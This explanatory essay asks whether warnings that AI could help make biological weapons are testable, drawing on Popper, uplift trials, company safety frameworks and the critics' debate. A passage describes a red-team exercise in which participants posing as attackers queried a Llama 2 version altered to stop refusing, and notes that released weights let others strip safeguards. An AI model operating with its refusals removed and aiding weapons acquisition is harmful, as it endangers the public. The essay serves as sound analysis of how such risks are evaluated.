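# The charge that warnings about AI and biological weapons are too vague to test

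## What the warnings say and what makes a claim testable

Since 2023, AI companies, researchers and government officials have warned that AI could help people make biological weapons. In June 2026, chief executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took the warning to the US Congress. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that they wanted a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their sales. Three months later, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reported a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, states more carefully that AI systems can "lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm", a passage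 that ASIS International's *2026 international safety report* highlighted for security managers.

These warnings are all AI-bio threat claims, meaning statements that AI raises the chance or the scale of deliberate biological harm. Critics complain that such claims rarely specify who would attack, with what kind of agent, how many people would die or by when, so that nothing could ever show them wrong. Judging that complaint requires a few terms from the field and from the philosophy of science.

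### The technology and its terms

The warnings concern two different kinds of software. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge quantities of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an early attempt to separate the two risks, argued that few people could cause large-scale biological harm and that chatbots could put existing capabilities within reach of more people. Early sceptics answered that search engines had already done so. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risk, argued in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting a synthesised answer on request is starkly different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. In spring 2025 SecureBio published a troubleshooting test meant to probe tacit knowledge, the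 practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists tested.

Biological design tools are AI models that learn from biological data and predict or design molecules and sequences. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins. Before 2020, determining a single structure could take a laboratory months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together. The worry is mainly that these tools could help an expert make a worse weapon, rather than that they could help more people make one. They are also hard to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience,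 got lost on AlphaFold's results page. This is becoming less of an obstacle as AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, learn to run specialist tools for users. A warning about "AI" may therefore refer to more attackers, worse weapons or both, and evidence about one of these may have no bearing on the other.

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with a stated baseline of other resources, such as internet search or the tools of a given year. If p₁ is the chance that someone completes the task with the model and p₀ is the chance with the baseline alone, uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀. People also quote the ratio p₁/p₀, which can leave a very different impression. A model that raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 triples the success rate, but 997 people in 1,000 still fail. The choice of baseline matters just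 as much, and *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, describes the trade-off. If developers compare each new model with whatever is available at the time, uplift can look flat or even fall while absolute ability climbs, because the other tools improve too. A fixed baseline year avoids this problem but may fit the world less well as time passes.

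A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Developers could instead set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, or on the computing power used in training. Most prefer ability because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, it is easier to measure than risk and tracks risk better than computing power does. But a model can reach a threshold without making an attack possible, since, as the Forum points out, an attacker with a very capable model may still have no laboratory or materials. A developer that says its model has reached a threshold is therefore describing the model's ability, not yet predicting an attack. That judgment also depends on how the developer interprets a word like "significant", which the Forum admits has no agreed definition.

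### What could count against a claim

People who call a warning "vague" often confuse vagueness with unfalsifiability. A vague claim has no settled meaning, so listeners cannot agree on which events would count as evidence for or against it. An unfalsifiable claim may be clear, but no possible observation would contradict it.

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability famous as the line between empirical science and everything else. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) wrote that "it must be possible for an empirical scientific system to be refuted by experience." "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this requirement. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is clear but does not meet it. Popper insisted that statements that fail this test still have meaning. A claim can also be vague but falsifiable. "There will be significant rain here tomorrow" is vague, but a cloudless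 day would refute it on anybody's reading, and people would disagree only about drizzle. A vague claim can be fixed by defining its terms, while an unfalsifiable one needs a different logical form.

The claim "AI could enable a biological attack" can be confirmed but not falsified. It logically resembles Popper's "there are white ravens", or "unicorns exist", the example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. One white raven would prove that white ravens exist, but no number of black ones would disprove it, because nobody can search all of space and time. Similarly, one attack in which AI clearly made the difference would confirm the warning, but a century without one would not refute it, since the right model or attacker might appear the following year. The word "could" makes the claim even harder to refute, because something that never happens may still have been possible.

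Popper saw two ways to make an untestable claim testable. The first is to set a limit. In a later note, he observed that the claim "after every 1 there will be a 0", applied to coin tosses, is irrefutable only if there is no limit on when the 0 may come. If it must come on the very next toss, a single toss can refute the claim. The second is to use a theory to work out where to look. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. By analogy, a warning that specifies which step of weapon-making a model makes easier, and for whom, gives researchers something to test long before any attack.

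Probability claims can be scored, though no single outcome strictly refutes them. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an AI-enabled attack next year at 3%. That estimate is compatible with both an attack and a quiet year. Popper accepted that this is true of probability claims in general. Even a very long run of heads does not strictly contradict the estimate that a coin is fair, although any sensible person would drop the estimate and treat it as "practically falsified". The usual scoring method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower is better. After a quiet year, the 3% forecast scores 0.0009 and a rival's 30% forecast scores 0.09. After an attack, they score about 0.94 and 0.49. Over many questions, the better calibrated forecaster tends to get the better overall score.

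But scoring forecasts of rare events is very slow. Suppose the true chance of an event is 3% a year, and one forecaster always answers 3% while another always answers 1%. The accurate forecaster's score is better by an average of (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004, a year, but chance typically shifts the difference between their scores by about 0.007. Telling the two apart at the usual standard of two standard errors would take more than a thousand yearly forecasts, even though one thinks the danger is three times as great as the other does. The historical record provides little data, because there have been fewer than a couple of dozen known biological attacks, according to an estimate Steph Batalis of Georgetown University gave Transformer.

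Even a complete record of an attack cannot settle a counterfactual claim, such as "the attack would not have succeeded without AI". Chat logs could prove that the attacker used a model, but not that the attacker needed it, because nobody can watch the same person try again without one. Researchers can instead compare similar people on the same task, giving some a model and the rest only the baseline. The nonprofit Active Site ran such a trial with 153 novices (people without specialist training), who attempted five biology laboratory tasks with either a mid-2025 language model or the internet alone. Transformer reported that only 5 to 7% of either group completed the three core tasks and that the models gave no significant help.

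If the groups were about equal in size, four or five people in each finished. A model that doubled the success rate might have produced ten finishers against five, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect of those models on those tasks, but weak evidence against a modest one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, interprets the wider set of controlled studies and benchmarks as suggesting that models provide substantially more help than the internet alone, and calls for larger studies to confirm this. Such studies are rare and expensive, and law and ethics restrict how closely they can approach real weapons work.

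Disagreement over what a trial proves is an instance of the standard objection to Popper. A theory makes predictions only when combined with other assumptions, so its defenders can blame those assumptions when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Nineteenth-century astronomers explained Uranus's odd orbit by proposing an unseen planet, and found Neptune where they had calculated it would be. Lakatos argued that if they had found nothing, they would have blamed the atmosphere or a hidden belt of asteroids and kept Newton's theory. Likewise, someone who expects large uplift can answer a negative trial by saying that the volunteers used the model badly or that newer models are better. A sceptic can answer a positive trial by saying that harmless tasks are not weapons work. Some of these replies are right;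 models have, for example, improved a great deal since mid-2025. Popper eventually accepted that revising the assumptions is ordinary scientific practice, and objected only to revisions whose sole purpose is to rescue the theory. The practical safeguard, which he had already urged, is for both sides to agree beforehand on what result would count as a refutation.

### One sentence and its gaps

"AI will soon help people make biological weapons" sounds like a definite prediction. Suppose Ruth and Omar both accept it, and someone asks each of them what they think it means.

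| What the sentence leaves open | Ruth's reading | Omar's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A trained microbiologist | A novice |
| Agent class | A non-transmissible toxin | A transmissible virus |
| Scale | A handful of people fall ill | Millions die |
| Date | Within 25 years | Within two years |
| Baseline | Better than a university library | Better than today's internet and all earlier AI models |
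| Probability | Nearly certain | Somewhat more likely than not |

Ruth expects the world to stay much as it is, with an occasional local crime in which the criminal used a chatbot to cut down on reading. Omar expects, on balance, a catastrophe before the decade ends, and would want governments to restrict models now. Suppose three years pass without a pandemic, and police arrest one microbiologist who made a little toxin and used a chatbot to summarise papers. Ruth would consider the prediction fulfilled. Omar's own expectation would have failed, but Omar could also truthfully say that the arrest fulfilled the prediction.

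Specialists disagree about which actors matter most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly enables novices, and most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors. People on either side of that debate could agree with Ruth and Omar's sentence, because it leaves the actor unspecified.

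Naming the actor, the class of agent and the scale makes a warning less vague, but no amount of waiting could refute it unless a date also replaces "soon" or "one day". Adding a baseline turns "help" into a counterfactual claim, which calls for a comparison group. A claim with a probability short of certainty can't be strictly falsified, but it can be scored, which may be the best available test for something as rare as a biological attack.

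Real warnings often include some of the details needed to test them. In an essay quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described malicious but otherwise average people gaining an easy way to kill millions, and warned that "sooner or later one of them will do it". This identifies the actor roughly and the scale fairly well. But the prediction applies only if the easy way exists, and "sooner or later" has no end date, so even if the condition were met, no number of years without such an attack would refute it.

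## The critics' case that the claims cannot be tested

In late 2023, researchers and policymakers were arguing over whether companies should publish the weights of their most powerful language models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run or alter the model without the developer's oversight. Opponents of publication often cited the risk of biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn asked what evidence these opponents had, and accused Open Philanthropy, a major funder, of paying for research that was "always going to give the same result no matter the state of the world".

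### Two demands on the evidence

1a3orn asked for at least two kinds of evidence from anyone who wanted to ban open models because of biological risk. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that models can or will supply information that people cannot easily get from other sources, such as textbooks or the internet. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. 1a3orn compared this with the atomic bomb, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

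The first demand is in effect for a measure of uplift over a stated baseline, and the second is for an estimate of how much that uplift changes the final outcome. Suppose an attack requires the right information and other things, such as materials, equipment and practical skill. Someone with only the internet has a 50% chance of getting the information right, someone with a model has a 90% chance, and either has a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing the rest. The model then raises the overall chance of success from 5 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. A trial that tested only information would show an uplift of 40 percentage points, but the uplift on the whole attack would be 0.04 percentage points.

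However, 1a3orn overstated the second principle. The essay argues that a model can add only marginally to the danger if lack of knowledge is only 0.1% of the difficulty. But the chances of completing each step multiply, so the model in this example nearly doubles the danger no matter how hard the other steps are. How worrying this is depends on how many people try and whether the model also helps with the other steps.

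To see whether the published evidence met these demands, 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that many policy specialists had praised. Some citations led to background material that hardly discussed the question. Others led to statements by AI companies that gave conclusions without the underlying data. One led to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, the overview that separated chatbots from design tools. It left open whether chatbots teach dangerous topics better than search engines do. The only experiment was an exercise by Soice and colleagues, in which three small groups of students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. No group tried the same task with a search engine, so the exercise had no baseline. Other policy documents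 cited it too, so what looked like a body of evidence consisted largely of this one test.

Not every criticism in the essay is sound. The policy paper had cited OpenAI's GPT-4 documentation on the redesign of harmful compounds. 1a3orn found only a passage about compounds that were "publicly available online", and took it as a sign that GPT-4 added nothing to what was already on the internet. But the redesigns may not have been public, even though the compounds were. In the comments, one reader who worried about AI risk called "more advocacy than science" a reasonably accurate if exaggerated description of the field's biological testing, but denied that the policy paper vastly misrepresented the evidence.

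The essay's main complaint was that nothing in this chain of citations, apart from company data, could have shown that open models are safe. 1a3orn argued that research supports a conclusion only if it could also have turned up evidence against it. This is close to Popper's requirement, but applied to the research behind a claim instead of the claim itself. The complaint was largely fair to the papers 1a3orn checked, but it no longer describes the field, because researchers at RAND, OpenAI and Active Site have since compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Those trials could have produced evidence for either side, and none found a statistically significant benefit on its main measure.

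### An experiment with no internet-only group

While 1a3orn was writing, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported an experiment in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Seventeen people, from non-experts to biology graduate students, spent one to three hours posing as openly malicious attackers seeking a transmissible virus from a past pandemic. They could search the web, and they questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its usual safeguards and one that other developers had altered to stop it refusing requests. The safeguarded version refused almost all malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always answered. No participant obtained all the information needed, though one came very close.

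Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were. Their comparison is decent evidence that safeguards change what a model will tell people, and that publishing the weights lets others remove them. It is not evidence of uplift, because every participant had both the models and the web, and there was no web-only group to show how much they would have found anyway. The team also acknowledged that enough information was already public for a sufficiently skilled person to acquire such an agent.

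One of the paper's authors, who was not speaking for the whole team, replied in the comments under *Propaganda or Science*. The team had considered a Google-only group before the experiment and decided against it "for various reasons". The author agreed that one would have made the work substantially more rigorous. The author also conceded that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but maintained that its main point, about future models, still stood. On this view, language models matter because they act as cheap expert tutors, so finding the same facts in a textbook proves little.

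1a3orn had already criticized a version of this argument in the paper. Gopal and colleagues had written that models can change what people do by making information easier to use, even if they provide nothing that is otherwise unattainable. 1a3orn parodied the passage by replacing language models with "Google search" and the internet with printed journals. The parody is as plausible as the original, yet few people would want to outlaw search engines because of it, so the argument cannot justify a ban by itself. Easier access may still matter, but measuring how much requires the kind of comparison that the experiment lacked.

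The author from Gopal's team also challenged sceptics to bet that language models would have roughly no effect on drug research or general biology over the next three to ten years, and suggested that anyone who refused should explain why weapons would be different. The bet improved on a bare warning because it had a time limit and an observable outcome. But a sceptic could lose it and still be right about weapons, if a lack of materials and hands-on skill stops most attackers. 1a3orn replied that models might speed up laboratory work in the generic way that Excel does, and that this would probably be good overall.

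### Marginal risk and the review of the evidence

The demand for a baseline soon became a general method. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their assessment:

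1. Specify the threat model, meaning who might cause what harm and how.
2. Analyse the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Analyse how difficult it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The hackathon run by Gopal and colleagues does reasonably well on the first step, since it specifies an attacker, a class of agent and a way open weights could matter. It fails on the fourth because it has no internet-only group. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. For biological weapons, they judged the research insufficient to say how large the marginal risk was. They concluded that it was low only in cases with evidence from earlier technology, such as automated searches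 for software flaws. They suggested that the debate was so contentious because different studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

Kapoor and Bommasani also co-wrote, with 11 others, a review devoted to biology, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024). The review examined the public evidence for two threat models: language models helping attackers gather information and plan, and biological design tools helping them create more dangerous agents. It called the research "nascent, often speculative in nature" or limited in its methods and transparency, and concluded that current language models and biological design tools posed no immediate risk.

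For language models, the review relied on four studies: the student exercise without a baseline, a RAND trial with 45 participants, an OpenAI trial with 100, and an Anthropic report, with no sample size, of "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, was involved in three of the four. All four covered only information and planning, and the reviewers knew of no study that linked better information to success at the later stages of an attack. For design tools, the review cited AlphaFold's shortcomings in drug design, the scarcity and cost of biological data, and the lack of any known case of harmful misuse.

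The review treats a lack of statistical significance too much like a lack of effect. Small studies like Active Site's can easily miss a modest benefit. The caption to the review's table of studies also describes every comparison with the internet as finding a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

Evidence since then has weakened the reviewers' reassuring conclusion more than it has weakened their criticism of methods. In the first version of the paper, they quoted OpenAI's judgment that its o1-preview and o1-mini models posed "limited risk", partly because the models could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. In the version for a June 2025 conference, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) replaced this with OpenAI's statement that its newer deep research system met the company's threshold for medium risk. They also added Anthropic's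 observation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology benchmarks, but kept the sentence about no immediate risk word for word.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons assistance. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined that decision and the tests that eight AI companies ran. Models were approaching perfect scores on most of the public tests and had overtaken experts on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, where human specialists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Epoch AI observed that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is highly ambiguous. The tests could therefore have counted against the warnings while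 models were weak, but now that models do well, researchers need harder tests to check the warnings, probably including physical laboratory trials.

In their review, Peppin and colleagues also judged that language models were unlikely to present a risk if they lacked specialised biological data or capabilities and could not interact with other stages of an attack. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that AI agents could operate both biological AI tools and laboratory equipment, so this reassurance no longer clearly covers the best systems. The review's criticism of methods holds up better, since in October 2025 *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an interim update, still called the evidence that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons "limited and contested".

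### Four complaints that need different remedies

Critics who call the warnings untestable may be objecting to undefined terms, a missing threat model, a missing date or probability, or the habit of answering every weak result by pointing to future models. A warning can have one of these faults without the others.

Some people who want companies to do more about the risk now share the sceptics' complaint about undefined terms. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies for SaferAI, a group that assesses how companies manage risk. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Anthropic's threshold, for example, referred to models that could "significantly help"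 people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Stelling and colleagues objected that this lumps together four types of weapon. The policy did specify a comparison with the online resources of 2023, for people with funding and up to a year to spend. The scores cover Anthropic's May 2025 version, which it replaced in February 2026.

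Peppin and colleagues complained most in 2025 that the warnings do not explain how an attack is supposed to happen, a problem that clear definitions would not fix. They wanted researchers to follow the whole chain from intention to release and to show where a model makes a difference. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Without a threat model, the same fact can support opposite conclusions. Gopal and colleagues cited an estimate that "as many as 30,000" researchers had the laboratory skills to assemble one kind of virus as a sign that the danger was growing. Peppin and colleagues argued that the barriers were high, citing estimates that the necessary skills and materials were limited to "only 30,000 people". Whether 30,000 is a lot depends on how many of those people might want to attack and how many more people a model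 would make capable of it.

A company could describe a scenario in detail and still not say how likely it is or when to expect it. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* asked in 2023 for even "off-the-cuff probabilities". The study by Stelling and colleagues, revised in 2026, found that none of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for the risks they identified. The complaint about dates is less fair to some early warnings. In 2023, Dario Amodei told Congress that extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all the missing steps. He gave a time frame and named a capability, but he did not give a numerical probability.

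Sceptics object most to the appeal to future models, because it seems to let a warning stand whatever the test results. In 2025, Peppin and colleagues argued that the information threat model needed more work before anyone could use it to assess more capable systems. 1a3orn had earlier asked, more bluntly, why Gopal and colleagues ran an experiment on a current model at all if their conclusion rested on what later ones would do. Gopal and colleagues put the word "future" in their title, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* stated that its focus was on forthcoming models. Both were therefore making predictions from the start, rather than rescuing a failed claim afterwards, which is what Popper objected to. But neither specified a level of ability or a year by which the danger should have appeared, so whenever a model fails to show the danger, the prediction can be moved to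 the next one. Another commenter on the essay raised the same problem in practical terms, saying it was very unclear which future systems safety advocates would ever allow companies to release openly.

### Weak evidence as a reason to leave the risk out

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, based its safety policy on these complaints. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) argued that studies of severe future risks were immature and often lacked clear threat models or developed methods. It claimed that research on biological risks, for example, "fails to account for entire risk chains" and does not systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere would instead focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and it wrote when announcing the framework that it was "not focused on speculative risks" (Cohere,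 2025). It did not explicitly exclude biological weapons, but they are not among the harms it assesses.

Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 10% for its coverage of known risks and another 10% for justifying what it left out. Its overall score was 8%, the lowest of the twelve. They objected that leaving out a risk already established in the literature "carries a high burden of proof", since the harm could be substantial and declining even to monitor for it requires a lot of confidence. They also wanted Cohere to cite the studies it was criticising. The framework does link to the review by Peppin and colleagues, three of whose authors, including the first and last, worked at Cohere. Cohere was therefore relying partly on its own staff for the case against testing its own products, though that doesn't make the review wrong, just as Open Philanthropy's grants did not make the warnings wrong.

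The review also gives Cohere less support than the framework suggests. Three of the four studies in its table compared language models with the internet, which is hard to reconcile with Cohere's complaint that such comparisons are missing. Cohere could have made a better argument based on who its customers are. It rated malicious uses such as writing malware as unlikely in business settings because employers control how staff use their tools, and it might have argued the same about biology. Instead it relied on the weakness of the research. But a study with no control group can't show whether uplift is large or small. Peppin and colleagues warned that to dismiss the possibility of AI increasing biological risk "would be irresponsible".

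## The case for acting on claims that cannot yet be tested

Cohere left biological weapons out of its safety policy because the evidence was weak, but other companies saw weak evidence as a reason to act. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, because it did not know whether the model could give people dangerous help with such weapons. OpenAI did much the same with two models that summer. The companies' defence is that a warning can justify precautions before anyone can test it, because waiting for proof could do far more harm than acting too early.

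### How the rule-out standard works

Under the rule-out standard, a developer states a capability threshold and tests whether a new model is clearly below it. If the tests show that it is, the developer can release the model with ordinary protections. If they don't, the developer adds safeguards, even though nobody has shown that the model has reached the threshold. In the Claude 4 system card, a safety document released with the model, Anthropic contrasted this with "rule-in" testing, which aims to show that a model has reached the threshold and is much harder to carry out.

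In one test of whether its new models were clearly below its threshold for weapons assistance, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had either Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, which averaged 25% for the internet group, 42% for the Sonnet 4 group and 63% for the Opus 4 group. Anthropic reported these results as uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It cleared Sonnet 4 but decided that Opus 4 was too close to the threshold to clear.

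Opus 4 therefore got Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous information, and tighter security against theft of the weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company also acted because it wanted the protections ready before it needed them and wanted to start improving them. It describes the step as provisional. A shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, adds that Anthropic might remove or adjust the measures if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

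OpenAI's procedure leaves more to judgment. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds" that they set in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper study. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks for users, as having High capability in biology, which it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company admitted in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

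The test results were mixed. On ten hard questions that depended on searching the literature, ChatGPT Agent got four right, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. On a virology troubleshooting test it did no better than its predecessors. Outside experts thought its answers approached a specialist's, but they also found mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months. OpenAI based its decision partly on the concern that earlier models had already been near the threshold and a series of small gains could carry a model across it. That concern is reasonable because a company that compares each model only with the last one may never see a jump large enough to alarm it.

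GPT-5 followed in August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the model was still "on the cusp" of the threshold, and the company treated it as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates. The High label is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-5 itself could do.

### A decision rule reported as a finding

"We act unless we can exclude it" is a decision rule. People can follow it, break it or think it unwise, but it is neither true nor false, so the complaint that nothing could refute it doesn't apply. "The model gives novices dangerous help" is a factual claim, and the complaint may well apply to it. "Our tests cannot exclude dangerous help" is a factual claim about the tests, and a company could truthfully make it even if the model were harmless. These statements are easy to confuse. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its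 Safety Commitments* was "slightly confused" about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had.

Journalists often reported the rule as a finding. In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. IBTimes UK went further in *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk, Strengthens Safety Measures*, reporting that testing "revealed it could assist non-experts in carrying out harmful actions". Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), was equally definite, although the article's first sentence used "might raise".

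Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, made the mistake easier by writing that the company "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, but also that "the risk is very real". Nolan quoted both remarks. They are compatible, because a risk can be real without being certain, but the second is more likely to be used in a headline.

Policy summaries can also drop the qualification. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a digital-policy project's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes companies' safeguards as a response to what advanced systems can do. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the same report, keeps the qualification, stating that companies added safeguards after tests "could not rule out the possibility" of meaningful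 help to novices. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* also keeps it, praising OpenAI for acting "even without definitive evidence of risk".

The same mistake can make a model sound safer than anyone has shown it to be. In September 2026, OpenAI kept its GPT-6 Astra model at High for biology, one level below Critical, the top level. Notebookcheck took this to mean that Astra "cannot create a novel deadly virus or chemical threat entirely on its own yet". OpenAI had reported scores below preliminary thresholds on a few stand-in tasks. Those scores are some evidence for Notebookcheck's conclusion but don't establish it.

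### Why a small probability can be enough

The main argument for acting early is about expected loss, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Let p be the yearly chance that an unprotected model leads to a catastrophe, L the loss if that happens, r the share of the risk that safeguards remove, and C their yearly cost, including the value of any useful work they prevent. The safeguards are worth having if p × r × L exceeds C.

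Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the argument without putting a number on p. It says a biological attack could do so much damage that the risk deserves priority even if few people ever attempt one. To show the scale, it cites estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion.

Suppose that a model without safeguards adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a pandemic that size, with about 10 million deaths. The expected loss is 1,000 lives and $1.38 billion a year. Safeguards that halve the risk save an expected 500 lives and $690 million a year, so they are well worth $100 million. Yet even without them, there is a 99.99% chance in any given year that the model would not cause such a pandemic. Someone who insisted on proof of danger before adding safeguards would probably wait a very long time, until a disaster provided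 it.

The expected-loss argument lowers the value of p that a warning has to establish, but somebody still has to give a reason for thinking p is that high. With these figures, and counting only money, the safeguards pay for themselves if p is above about 1 in 69,000. If p is 1 in 10 million, they save $690,000 a year and cost $100 million. Because L is so large, anyone free to choose p can justify almost any precaution.

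The reasons available in 2025 were probably good enough for measures that impose little burden. Epoch AI concluded that company tests were not strong evidence that language models could help amateurs develop biological weapons, but it thought Anthropic was "largely justified" because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. That is a fair defence of filters that block a narrow range of answers, but a much weaker defence of banning open models, the policy 1a3orn was attacking, because a ban would impose a far greater burden.

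### Weak tests and missing standards of proof

The weaker a test is, the easier it is for a developer to say truthfully that it cannot rule out a risk. Suppose a developer will clear a model only if a trial excludes, with 95% confidence, an uplift of 10 percentage points or more. Suppose also that the model is useless to an attacker, and a quarter of the participants succeed with or without it. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 4 points, and the developer can clear the model. It can't do so with only 10 people per group, because the margin grows to about 38 points. To have an 80% chance of clearing this harmless model, the developer would need nearly 300 people per group, almost four times as many in total as took part in Active Site's laboratory trial.

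A defender can answer that it would be worse to require safeguards only after a company had proved its model dangerous, because a weak test would then mean no safeguards. Epoch AI noted that companies have an incentive to avoid such burdens by testing too little. Under the rule-out standard, a company that tests poorly must keep its safeguards, so it has a reason to test better.

That incentive fades once a company has built the safeguards. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 protections for every model with similar or greater general capabilities, and by February 2026 it was reserving the expensive uplift trial for weaker models. Its report on Opus 4.6 reuses the trial result from Opus 4. Nine months after calling the protections provisional, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 posed. The policy is cautious and saves money, but it means that an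 uplift trial is unlikely to show that one of Anthropic's best models doesn't need the protections.

Anthropic also left the standard of proof unclear. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the range the company had called acceptable and below the 2.8 it later listed as the "ASL-3 threshold". Anthropic had a good statistical reason for refusing to clear the model, because the groups were so small that the internet group could easily have scored 22.5% instead of 25%, which would have raised the ratio to 2.8. But it did not publish how far below 2.8 a model had to be to be cleared.

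Epoch AI pointed out that the upper limit of five times the internet group's 25% would be 125%. The alternative criterion, a raw gain of 0.8, would have required 105%. Unless the scale went above 100%, the trial could have cleared Opus 4 or left its risk uncertain, but no result could have met either criterion for significant added risk.

OpenAI's reliance on overall judgment creates a similar problem. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. Taken alone, this would mean that no low score could clear a model. In practice, the advisory group may clear a model whose automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, but it doesn't have to. The AI Lab Watch post *ChatGPT Agent* observed that the model performed similarly to o3, which OpenAI had not rated High, so it is hard to say what result would have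 kept ChatGPT Agent from being rated High.

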